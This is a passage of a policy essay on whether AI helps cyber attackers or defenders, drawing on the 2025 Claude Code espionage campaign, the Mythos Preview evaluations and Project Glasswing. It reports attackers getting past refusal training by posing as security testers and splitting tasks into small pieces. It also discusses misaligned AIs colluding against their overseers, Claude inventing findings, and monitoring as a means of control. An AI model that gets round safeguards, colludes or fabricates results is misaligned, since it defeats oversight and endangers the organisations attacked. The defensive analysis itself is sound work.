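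The condition applies to only part of the case against nonproliferation. Even if a restriction became desirable, it could still be impossible to enforce, and it could leave a country dependent on a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor don't say what governments should do in that situation, beyond their general advice to be ready to change course.

The sentence is also limited to tools that find flaws, and doesn't cover tools that write exploits or carry out attacks. Suppose AI helps developers remove most flaws before release but also lets attackers turn each new patch into a working exploit within an hour. Automated detection would favour defenders, but people who hadn't yet installed the patch would be in more danger than before. Whether to restrict the model would depend on both effects, since most general-purpose models that can either find flaws or write exploits can probably do some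 of the other.

The essay also doesn't say how anyone would know that the balance between attackers and defenders had changed. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to measure this balance in each field instead of looking only at what attackers can do, but they propose no measure for cybersecurity. The National Academies expect AI's effects on the balance to be significant and difficult to measure. A usable test might specify how far the rate of exploitation must exceed the rate of patching, and for how long.

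The condition is also hard to test, as is the normal-technology view as a whole, because if attackers pull ahead, a supporter can always answer that defenders should have invested more. To be testable, the condition needs a point at which investment counts as having failed or as taking too long.

### Whether the speed of progress matters

In Part I, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument for slow effects holds even if progress in AI methods can be "arbitrarily sped up". *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published later, extends this to AI that improves its own capabilities. Effects depend on what people do with a model, so governments and firms have many chances to intervene between a laboratory advance and its effects.

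This is plausible for economic growth, but in cybersecurity attackers may not face the same delays as defenders. The guide notes that deployment, meaning the release of a new capability to users, can now be almost instant. An attacker needs only that access, and the company under attack can be harmed even if it has never used AI.

The AI Futures Project makes a general version of this objection. It thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users of AI, though the most aggressive ones will set the pace of adoption. Its examples are doctors, lawyers and programmers who started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions, but the point applies at least as well to criminals.

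The defenders' advantage also depends on how quickly the tools improve. Suppose the maintainers of some software can fix ten serious flaws a month and existing tools find eight, so there is no backlog. If a new model finds 30 a month, the backlog grows by 20 a month, and anyone else with that model can find many of the same flaws. If the increase from eight to 30 had taken five years, the maintainers might have hired more people or automated some of the repairs. The tools are equally good in the end, but the sudden improvement leaves users exposed for longer.

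Premise 5 is therefore doubtful for cybersecurity if it means that policymakers can ignore how fast capabilities grow. Narayanan and Kapoor don't consistently read it that way. In the 2024 post they asked *red teams*, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to give early warning when AI could automate a whole attack, from gathering information to hiding the traces, and the essay also recommends early-warning systems. A more defensible reading is that slowing research is the wrong way to intervene. The case for downstream defences doesn't depend on either reading, and those defences become more urgent if progress is fast.

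### How capable the essay expects AI to become

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, discuss ways of controlling agents, and accept that capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. They also call sudden improvements in AI methods "certainly possible". The AI Futures Project mischaracterises this world as one where AI remains "minimally-intelligent and unagentic", and accepts that ordinary controls might work indefinitely in it.

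*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from May 2026, doubts that Narayanan and Kapoor really accept indefinite growth in AI capabilities. It points to their prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The two positions are compatible, because capabilities can keep growing even if people are already near the limit of what is possible at some tasks. But Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that AI will far surpass people in relatively few real-world intellectual tasks. They think human slowness rarely matters outside games like chess, and that where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build narrow tools for the parts that require speed.

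"AI as Normal Technology" doesn't say whether finding software flaws is one of the exceptions. It seems likely to be one, since fuzzers already test code far faster than any person could. The argument could still hold, because it compares AI with people who are using AI, and defenders would have the same fast tools. But it would then depend even more on defenders having access to those tools and adopting them.

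The 2026 critique accepts that the essay's conclusions about resilience and decentralisation can survive its objections. Its author thinks AI's abnormality makes it especially important not to slow down defensive work. Narayanan and Kapoor also agree with the AI Futures Project on some points. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement of November 2025, they and three *AI 2027* authors agreed that deploying AI may help defenders respond to cyberattacks, and that parties other than AI companies will have to build some of the defences. Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted that the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if, within a decade, someone develops and deploys AI that can learn, adapt and act independently at least as well as the best humans.

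### The same defences against misaligned AI

Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to misaligned AI, which acts against the intent of its developer or user. They consider a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI speculative, meaning further research might show that the true risk is zero. They still recommend preparing for it, and expect the main protection to come from defences that also work against human misuse, including better cybersecurity and stronger critical infrastructure.

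By this reasoning, an AI trying to take over a power company's network would face the same access limits and patched software as a human intruder, and a patch works whatever the intruder's motives. Defenders would also have some extra advantages, such as being able to examine the AI's internal workings, though Narayanan and Kapoor note that the value of this depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in understanding it.

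This works best when the AI is trying to get in from outside. But under premise 3, defenders would let powerful AI into their own systems to look for flaws. The AI Futures Project objects that if the attackers' and the defenders' AIs are both misaligned, "there is no defense". In the worst ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China use AI to defend against each other, and the two AIs make a deal. The group allows that defence might be possible if only some of the AIs were misaligned. It compares the problem to espionage, where even an agency with excellent cybersecurity has to worry that some of its employees are working for the other side.

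Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on monitoring, narrow permissions, and simpler, more reliable AI systems that supervise more capable ones. In the statement published by Asterisk, both groups agreed that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and shouldn't depend on alignment alone. They disagree about whether the other controls will keep working as AI becomes much more capable than people. Narrow permissions also hinder defenders, because a security tool that can read all of a company's code will find flaws that a more restricted one would miss.

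## 2025: objections about fast attackers and slow organisations

In Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, defenders have the advantage over attackers if they have time to search their own systems, write fixes and install them. In 2025 critics doubted that defenders would have that time. The AI Futures Project argued that AI would improve too fast for defences to keep up. Others argued that many organisations would be vulnerable however fast AI improved, because they barely used the defences they already had.

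### Whether AI will improve too quickly

The essay appeared in April 2025. That month, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, debated how suddenly AI's effects might arrive. Narayanan said that AI will often have to learn by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which limits how fast it can improve. The essay gives the example of self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because each round of road testing had to go safely before developers could try a larger one.

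The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. It argues that self-driving cars took so long because AI needed far more examples than a person does, and that future AI may not need so many. The group expects AI to begin rapidly improving itself within two to ten years.

This speed limit looks weak in cybersecurity. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, points out that a computer can often check whether a model has found or exploited a flaw, so developers can train models on many practice attacks without waiting for customers or harming anyone. Between February and May 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, rose from 20% to about 55%. Withers adds that models did better in tests than in real operations, where it is much harder to tell whether a single step has brought an intruder closer to the goal.

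Narayanan told Cotra that a slow takeoff was core to his thinking. But his argument about safety relies on a narrower claim, the *continuity hypothesis* that dangerous AI behaviour will show up in smaller harms before it can cause severe ones. If weak models spread first, people can build up what he calls an "immune system" and strengthen it as models improve. He worries that restrictions would prevent the small harms, and that if the restrictions then failed, people would have had no practice before facing a very strong model.

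Cotra asked why he expected enough warning. He said he thinks progress is continuous by default, and that researchers can make it more so by structuring their work well. He also said policy would be in a very bad position without this hypothesis, because people could demand costly preparations for almost anything, even for aliens landing tomorrow without warning.

The comparison with aliens is better read as a demand that anyone who proposes burdensome measures should name something observable that would justify them. It doesn't show that the hypothesis is true. If continuity depends partly on how researchers work, only those who look for the warning may see it. Narayanan more or less accepts this. He said that if no early warning comes, the most likely reason is that people weren't doing enough of the right kinds of measurement.

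The AI Futures Project prefers a comparison with Covid-19. In early March 2020, some people thought a pandemic was too speculative to worry about, because nobody had shown that the virus would spread in other countries as it had in Wuhan. The group thinks those people should have acted on their best guess instead of waiting for certainty.

It also agrees with Narayanan that progress will be continuous, but argues that this is not reassuring, because an exponential curve is continuous too. It compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which "you still wouldn't want to ski down" even though it rises gradually from one millimetre to the next.

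The amount of warning that small harms give depends on how fast AI improves. As a rough calculation, if small harms appear when AI is a quarter as capable as it must be to cause severe ones, its capability has to double twice in between. Withers cites the evaluation group METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. If capability doubled at that rate, defenders would have about 14 months' warning. If AI began to improve itself and its capability doubled every two months, they would have four months. The continuity hypothesis holds in both cases, but an organisation that needs two years to replace its old systems would finish too late in both.

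Cotra suggested that the public might see few small harms, because AI companies might use their models mainly to build better models and put little effort into products until the models were far more capable. Narayanan thought this unlikely, since he expects much of the learning to come from deployment. But he said his views would change substantially if it turned out that companies were rapidly handing broad decisions to AI, and he supported measures that would let outsiders see whether this was happening.

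Narayanan's best reply on cybersecurity is that defences can speed up too, because defenders can also automate their scanning. He said that people ignore layered defences when they argue that an attacker can automatically probe a million points in a system and needs only one to give way. He thought the world was "in a pretty good place" on cybersecurity, unlike on pandemics. But if the balance shifted toward attackers as models became more capable, he said, it might be time to consider where to apply the brakes.

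That is a clearer test than the essay offers, though someone would still have to measure the balance. Narayanan wanted regular contests like the Cyber Grand Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran for two years until 2016. Automated systems competed against one another, and their defences had to work in seconds. DARPA later held an AI Cyber Challenge. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron on Schneier on Security, reports that seven teams found 54 flaws there in four hours of computing time. But the organisers had planted flaws for the teams to find and patch, and nobody was attacking, so the result is good evidence that defenders can automate the work but little evidence about who would win.

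Narayanan's reply therefore works for organisations that automate their defences about as fast as attackers automate their attacks, but many organisations haven't automated much.

### Organisations that barely use the defences they have

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, which Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone presented in August 2025, objects that equal access to AI doesn't guarantee that attackers and defenders will use it equally. A company that could run the best model on its own code is no safer if it never does so.

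They start from a 2019 result by Garfinkel and Dafoe. When attackers and defenders both invest more in cybersecurity, the increase tends to help attackers if investment was low and defenders if it was already high.

A hypothetical program with 100 equally obscure flaws shows why. Attacker and defender search it independently, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. If each finds ten flaws, the defender will probably have fixed only one of the attacker's ten, which leaves nine to exploit. If each finds 50, about 25 are left. If each finds 90, about nine are left, and if each finds 99, about one. So as both sides' tools improve equally, the number of exploitable flaws rises before it falls. But if the defender has access to the same improved tools and carries on as before, the attacker might find 90 flaws while the defender still finds ten, which would leave about 81 to exploit.

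Real programs keep changing, and they may have far more flaws than anybody can find. But Murphy and Stone are mainly concerned with who invests in security. A few large technology companies, which they call leading-edge, spend heavily on it and can quickly turn new research into working defences. Most firms treat security as one priority among many. They use the term *trailing-edge organisations* for firms that run old software, have too few security staff and struggle to install patches promptly. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

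Their main case is Equifax, an American credit reporting agency with a security chief, an IT department and regular audits. On 6 March 2017 the Apache foundation announced a serious flaw in Struts, a free tool for building web applications. The US government alerted Equifax, which circulated the warning and patched its systems within days, but missed one application in an old part of the network. Attackers got in on 13 May, and Equifax didn't notice them until the end of July, when it shut the application down. By then they had taken records on about 148 million Americans.

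Equifax relied on employees to remember which software ran where. An audit years earlier had found eight weaknesses in how it handled patches and recommended automatic patching and an accurate inventory of its systems, but the company had not carried out those recommendations when the attackers arrived. Responsibility was split between two executives whose teams communicated badly. None of this involved AI, and Murphy and Stone accept that one case doesn't prove a trend. But the case suggests that access to better tools would not have been enough, since Equifax had already failed to adopt simpler ones.

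Most organisations with poor security have escaped serious attacks. Murphy and Stone think this is because skilled attackers were scarce. Intrusions took a lot of human work, relatively few people had the skills, and many who did could earn a good living legally. The risk of arrest put off others. A firm that looked unprofitable to attack could reasonably spend little on defence, at least if it ignored the harm to its customers.

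AI weakens each of these protections. It can do more of the labour and coach less skilled people. It can also remove clues that investigators use to identify attackers, such as reused code, working hours and habits of style. It shortens the time between the announcement of a flaw and a working exploit. One of the two authors used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working from the flaws' published descriptions and the software's public change history.

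Murphy and Stone accept that AI helps defenders too. They expect it to write fixes faster, but point out that many attacks succeed long after a fix exists. (The backlog of unpatched open-source flaws in 2026 suggests that writing fixes can also be a bottleneck.) AI can cheaply review new code before release, though most of the code in use is already written. It could keep an inventory of a company's systems, which might have turned up the application that Equifax forgot. They also expect defenders eventually to gain a decisive advantage in spotting intruders on their networks, because an intruder can't do what it came to do and stay hidden forever. But every company's network is different, so inventories and monitoring take money and staff to set up, and trailing-edge organisations are short of both. If attacks rose sharply, many of these organisations would try to hire from the same small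 pool of specialists at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that a slow organisation can benefit from AI without adopting it. If a software company uses AI to find and fix flaws, all its customers get the safer version, and those whose software runs in the company's cloud don't have to install it. Murphy and Stone agree that cloud software gets patched much faster than software that organisations run themselves. Withers adds that defenders can pool what they know about attacks, while attackers usually have to work in secret.

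This help can take a long time to reach everyone. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers steal sensitive data from servers. The fix was simple, and web server operators could install it quickly. Owners of industrial control systems and other devices that used OpenSSL had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its product. Some of the manufacturers had gone out of business, so their devices never received the fix.

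Murphy and Stone's proposed remedies would fit easily into a resilience policy. They want organisations to give one senior person authority over security, list all their systems, measure how long patches take to reach every machine, check suppliers' security records and start using AI to review code. They want governments to subsidise audits for small firms and let people sue companies that lose their data through negligence. The objection therefore does less damage to Narayanan and Kapoor's advice than to their expectation that defenders will benefit.

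### When defenders can expect to gain

Two policy studies from 2025 set out conditions under which AI would help defenders more than attackers. Lohn's CSET brief, published in May, gives two conditions, reliability and keeping pace with newly discovered flaws. Reliability matters more to defenders because a faulty patch can cause the damage it was meant to prevent. Attackers can tolerate more errors but need new ideas. Lohn worries that AI developers get more praise for systems with novel abilities than for systems that do simple tasks without mistakes, and wants funders and researchers to change that.

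To help defenders keep pace, he recommends investing in *live patching*, which installs a fix without shutting the system down. Many organisations delay patches because they can't tolerate the interruption, and AI that writes patches faster would only add to the patches waiting to be installed. He also wants more software to come with a mathematical proof that it lacks certain kinds of flaw. Even a very capable attacker couldn't find those flaws in such software, but so far developers have proved only a few small pieces of software secure in this way.

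Other measures slow an intruder down. A system can lock an account after several wrong passwords, limit suspicious connections, or require a person's approval before anyone deletes or encrypts important files. These measures remove some of the speed that AI gives attackers and place little burden on defenders. Lohn wants operators of critical systems to rehearse for the discovery of many flaws at once, including deciding when to switch systems off.

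In the CNAS study, published in September, Withers also expects AI to favour defenders slightly, because it can watch large networks around the clock and respond as fast as an automated attack moves. He describes three developments that could reverse this.

One objection is the cost of running the best models. Ordinary security software costs almost nothing to run on one more machine. If a thorough search by a leading model hypothetically costs $1,000 per system, a company with 5,000 systems would pay $5 million to check them all. An attacker could check ten for $10,000 and might need only one to be vulnerable. The price of a given level of capability has fallen by at least a factor of ten a year, but this helps defenders less if attackers always use the newest model and keep getting better results by running it for longer.

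Withers also worries about AI that can carry out an entire attack. Today's most sophisticated operations can take months to prepare, so it is hard for a state to time one to coincide with an invasion. He thinks this helps explain why Russian cyberattacks played only a modest part in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If AI removed most of the preparation, such attacks would become more useful in war and might escalate before officials could react. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't address this case because it excludes military AI.

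Withers's remaining concern, which Lohn shares, is that AI is unreliable. An attacker can profit from a tool that fails nine times out of ten, but a defender may stop using a tool that breaks a working system. Faster exploits will push organisations to install patches automatically, but a faulty update can cause widespread disruption, as one from the security company CrowdStrike did in July 2024. A hospital manager may therefore be sensible to delay a patch in order to test it.

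Both studies' findings allow for large improvements from ordinary security measures. In 2007 the non-profit MITRE listed 13 "unforgivable" vulnerabilities, which were common, well documented and easy to detect. Software makers could have removed these without AI, but Withers notes that most are still on MITRE's list of persistent and dangerous weaknesses.

### How exposure depends on both sides' speed

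A simple example separates the harm done by faster attackers from the harm done by slow patching. Count the days from the disclosure of a flaw, and assume that a patch is available at once. An organisation's exposure is the number of days it takes to patch minus the number of days attackers take to produce a working exploit. If it patches first, its exposure is zero:

exposure = max(0, days to patch − days to exploit)

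In this invented example, a well-run firm takes seven days to patch and a hospital takes 120. Microsoft's automatic update service does take about a week. The last row shows the same hospital after it cuts its patching time to two weeks, the figure in the UK survey.

| Organisation | Days to patch | Exposure if exploits take 30 days | Exposure if exploits take 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 7 | 0 | 6 |
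| Hospital | 120 | 90 | 119 |
| Hospital with faster patching | 14 | 0 | 13 |

The careful firm used to finish patching more than three weeks before attackers were ready. When exploits arrive after one day instead of 30, it is exposed for six days although it has done nothing differently. To avoid any exposure, it would have to patch within a day, which few organisations can do without automation. Schneier on Security argues more generally that people can no longer assume, as they long have, that they will have time to patch after a flaw becomes known.

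Faster attackers raise the hospital's exposure from 90 days to 119, but about three quarters of that total was already there because the hospital patches slowly. If it patched in two weeks, it would be exposed to the fast attackers for only 13 days, far less than its original 90 days with slow ones. It could do this with an accurate list of its machines, a person with authority to interrupt other work, and suppliers that send out fixes promptly. Some medical devices will still have to wait for a maintenance window, but the hospital could cut them off from the rest of its network until then.

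This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on strengthening existing defences, at least for organisations with a lot of room to improve. It applies less to those that already follow good practice, which will need new methods. Schneier, Adkins and Evron imagine organisations using AI to find flaws in the software they run and writing their own patches without waiting for the maker. They call this speculation and note that it raises the question of who is liable if a patch breaks something.

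The formula leaves out how many attackers are looking. If AI also makes attacks cheaper, as Murphy and Stone expect, each exposed day becomes more dangerous. Suppose the hospital used to face one serious attempt every 30 exposed days and now faces one every three. Attempts during the life of a flaw would rise from three to about 40, although the hospital's exposure has grown by only a third. Faster patching would still help, since the hospital would face only about four attempts in 13 exposed days.

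The formula also assumes that the patch comes out before anyone exploits the flaw. If attackers start a week before the patch, the days to exploit become minus seven, and exposure rises to 14 days for the firm and 127 for the hospital. For the first seven days neither can patch, so both rely on their other defences.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The critics soon had a real case to cite. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group of hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' systems. The main source is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published two months later. The company judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies,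 and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent between two and ten minutes reviewing the results. At the busiest time Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic had first written "thousands of requests per second", and corrected this the next day.)

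The company doesn't say exactly how many intrusions succeeded, but five out of 30 would be about 17%. Nobody knows how a human team would have done against the same targets, so we can't tell from this figure whether AI made success more likely. It may matter more that each attempt took so little human effort. If people do only a tenth to a fifth of the work, the same staff could in principle attack five to ten times as many organisations. Even at half the success rate, they would break into more organisations than before.

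This strongly supports Murphy and Stone, whose argument depends on skilled labour having been the main limit on attacks. The attackers also adopted an AI agent for serious work while many companies were still deciding how to use one. Writing in The National Interest that December, Lohn saw the danger less in new tools than in the breakdown of layered defence against attackers who can adapt and work at large scale, according to CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025). Layers help partly because getting through each one takes time and persistence, which an AI agent can readily supply. That weakens one of Narayanan's replies to Cotra.

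Supporters of the normal-technology view could point to other details of the attack. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on freely available security-testing tools, so measures that stop people with those tools should also have worked here. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Its training to refuse harmful requests failed when the attackers posed as security firms testing their clients' defences and gave it the work in small, innocent-looking pieces. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a model often lacks the context to recognise misuse.

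Anthropic stopped the campaign by monitoring use of the model, which it hosted. It noticed the sustained pattern of activity, spent ten days tracing it and banned the accounts as it found them, but by then some of the intrusions had succeeded. It could not have done this if the attackers had downloaded an open-weight model, and it can't say how many similar campaigns used other companies' models.

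The case also fits the continuity hypothesis. In June 2025 Anthropic had identified an attacker who used Claude for extortion while people directed the work closely. By September people were doing only 10 to 20% of the work, and the attacks were still well short of a catastrophe. Defenders had the kind of warning Narayanan expected. But the two discoveries were only about three months apart, and Anthropic reported that cyber capabilities had doubled in six months in its tests. If small harms appear at a quarter of the capability needed for severe ones, as assumed earlier, defenders would have two doublings, or a year, to prepare. Equifax had spent two years on a plan to modernise its security and had not finished when attackers got in.

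## April to June 2026: Claude Mythos and the comparison with earlier tools

On 7 April 2026, less than five months after its report on the espionage campaign, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that could find flaws in heavily tested software and write working exploits for some of them. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable tool. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AI that finds flaws tends to help defenders more than attackers, as fuzzers did.

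### What the model did

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system and told the model, in effect, to find a vulnerability. The model rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain one, and the researchers assigned separate copies of the model to the highest-rated files. Each copy read the code, ran the program to test suspected vulnerabilities, and wrote a report with a demonstration. Another copy then filtered out trivial findings.

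The model found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It would let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responded over the network. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

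The change in exploit-writing was larger. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs the code in web pages. It turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Mozilla had already patched these flaws, and the test ran the engine alone, without the browser's sandbox. Carlini and colleagues also ran both models on about 7,000 entry points in programs from OSS-Fuzz and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and went no higher, while Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs.

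In one case, the model built a Linux exploit from two known flaws. The first let it read a single byte of memory it should not have seen. By repeating this, it read enough to work out where the operating system kept its code. Linux blocks programs that try to copy sensitive memory this way, so the model looked for areas the protection didn't cover. It then used the second flaw to give itself an administrator's powers. The work took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

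Mythos found a flaw in one program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but couldn't produce a working exploit. Outsiders couldn't verify much of Anthropic's account, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched in April and the company couldn't safely describe them. Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic fingerprints of some undisclosed findings, so that anyone can check later that the team had them at the time.

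The British government's institute, AISI, reports its own tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Some were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a deliberately weak system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network and tested whether models could take it over. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploration to full control, and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took full control in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

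It failed on a second simulation of an industrial site, where it got stuck in the ordinary office systems. AISI later tested a newer version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version took over the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial site in three.

Nobody was defending these networks, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. It also started with network access, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had access. Many of the trailing-edge organisations that Murphy and Stone worried about have systems like these.

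### How far ahead of the trend

Narayanan's continuity hypothesis depends on progress being gradual enough for people to see small harms and respond. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on 11 June, reviews the public evidence and estimates the size of the jump. The research group combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit-writing, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they were using results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on older tests.

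In the earlier rough calculation, defenders had 14 months between small harms and severe ones if capability doubled every seven months. A seven-month jump would cut that in half. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. At that rate, two doublings take a little over nine months, so the same jump would leave defenders about two months. These calculations mix different measures of capability, so they are only a rough guide. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's trends, but AISI had only six tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and the models completed nearly all of them. AISI couldn't tell whether progress had sped up permanently.

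In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the model itself broke the trend, given its size and the time since its predecessors. But he thinks developers' renewed ability to build larger models is a break.

Steady progress can produce a sudden change in what attackers can do. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 75% of the time will succeed about once in 300 attempts. At 90% it will succeed about once in eight, and at 95% more than once in three. This may partly explain why successes in the Firefox test went from two to 181 while Epoch AI's index moved by months' worth of progress. Such jumps pose a difficulty for the continuity hypothesis, because a model that almost never completes an exploit does almost no harm of this kind, so there is little warning of what a slightly better one will do.

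The jump still came with some warning. Opus 4.6 had been finding serious flaws since February, and Anthropic discovered the jump in its own tests before any attacker had the model. Narayanan had asked for this sort of measurement, but it helped other people only because Anthropic chose to act on it.

Epoch AI found it much harder to say whether Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws, because no existing test of this skill was hard enough to separate the leading models. Serious flaws published by 21 large organisations reached 2.4 times their 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. This rise could reflect a much bigger budget for searching as well as a better model, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws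 Anthropic had publicised, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

The data-transfer software curl is a stricter test, because its maintainers had reportedly already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities, and the maintainers accepted one, of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found more than the earlier tools had. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. Epoch AI, more cautiously, thinks the practical gain probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Both save time for reviewers, who had little to spare, as the disclosure figures would show.

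### Project Glasswing

Anthropic named its early-access programme Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) listed Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase among the launch partners. The programme had about 50 partners by late May and later added roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

Anthropic meant the access to be unequal. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls Glasswing a "differential access program", and Anthropic speaks of giving the most important defenders an "asymmetric advantage". With Glasswing, Anthropic tried to create the case that Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 post had left out, where only defenders have offensive tools for a time. Good results from Glasswing therefore can't show that defenders win when attackers have the same access.

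Mozilla's Firefox team had perhaps the best results. It fixed 22 security flaws in Firefox 148 after searching it with Opus 4.6, then fixed 271 in Firefox 150 after searching with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes a team that had been working around the clock since February, so some of the increase may come from extra effort. Mozilla also employs people to fix its own code, and Firefox can update itself, so the fixes reach most users with little effort from them.

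Mozilla expects defenders to win "decisively". It argues that attackers have had an advantage because people could find flaws that machines couldn't. An attacker could spend months of skilled work on one flaw, while a defender couldn't put that much work into every part of a browser. If machines can find everything that people can, defenders can find the flaws with little effort too, and Mozilla believes the number of flaws is finite. It has seen no type of flaw that a skilled person could find and the model couldn't, or the reverse.

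The curl result could mean that a well-searched program has few flaws left, or that all the AI tools miss the same flaws. Mozilla also adds the condition that developers keep their code simple enough for people to understand. AI-written code could make that harder and add new flaws as fast as the old ones disappear.

### From finding flaws to fixing them

Six weeks into the programme, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Anthropic had also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws it rated serious. They judged 90.6% of these to be real and 62.4% to be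 serious.

Anthropic concluded that finding flaws was no longer the slow part and that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch what AI had found. For each flaw, a reviewer has to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report. A maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to design a patch, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw.

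Anthropic keeps a public count of the open-source flaws. Coopersmith (2026) passed on the first figures to a security mailing list in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The latest figures, from Anthropic (2026), go up to 2 November and include flaws of every severity.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
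| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled between the two dates, but the number not known to be patched tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Over that period Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws and maintainers patched 532, fewer than one for every six reported.

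In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: many reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. By November the age of the reports explained less of the low number. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those flaws in more than five months. Patches that Anthropic missed could raise that figure. The count covers patches that maintainers have released, which many users may not have installed.

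The review stage also had a backlog. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws. Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 reports without that review, in some cases at their request. This warns maintainers sooner but leaves them to sort out any false alarms.

An outside check in September raised doubts about how many of the findings deserve urgent attention. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that their own contractors' ratings exactly matched the model's in 89% of 198 cases. The samples differ, but maintainers know better than contractors whether an attacker can reach the faulty code.

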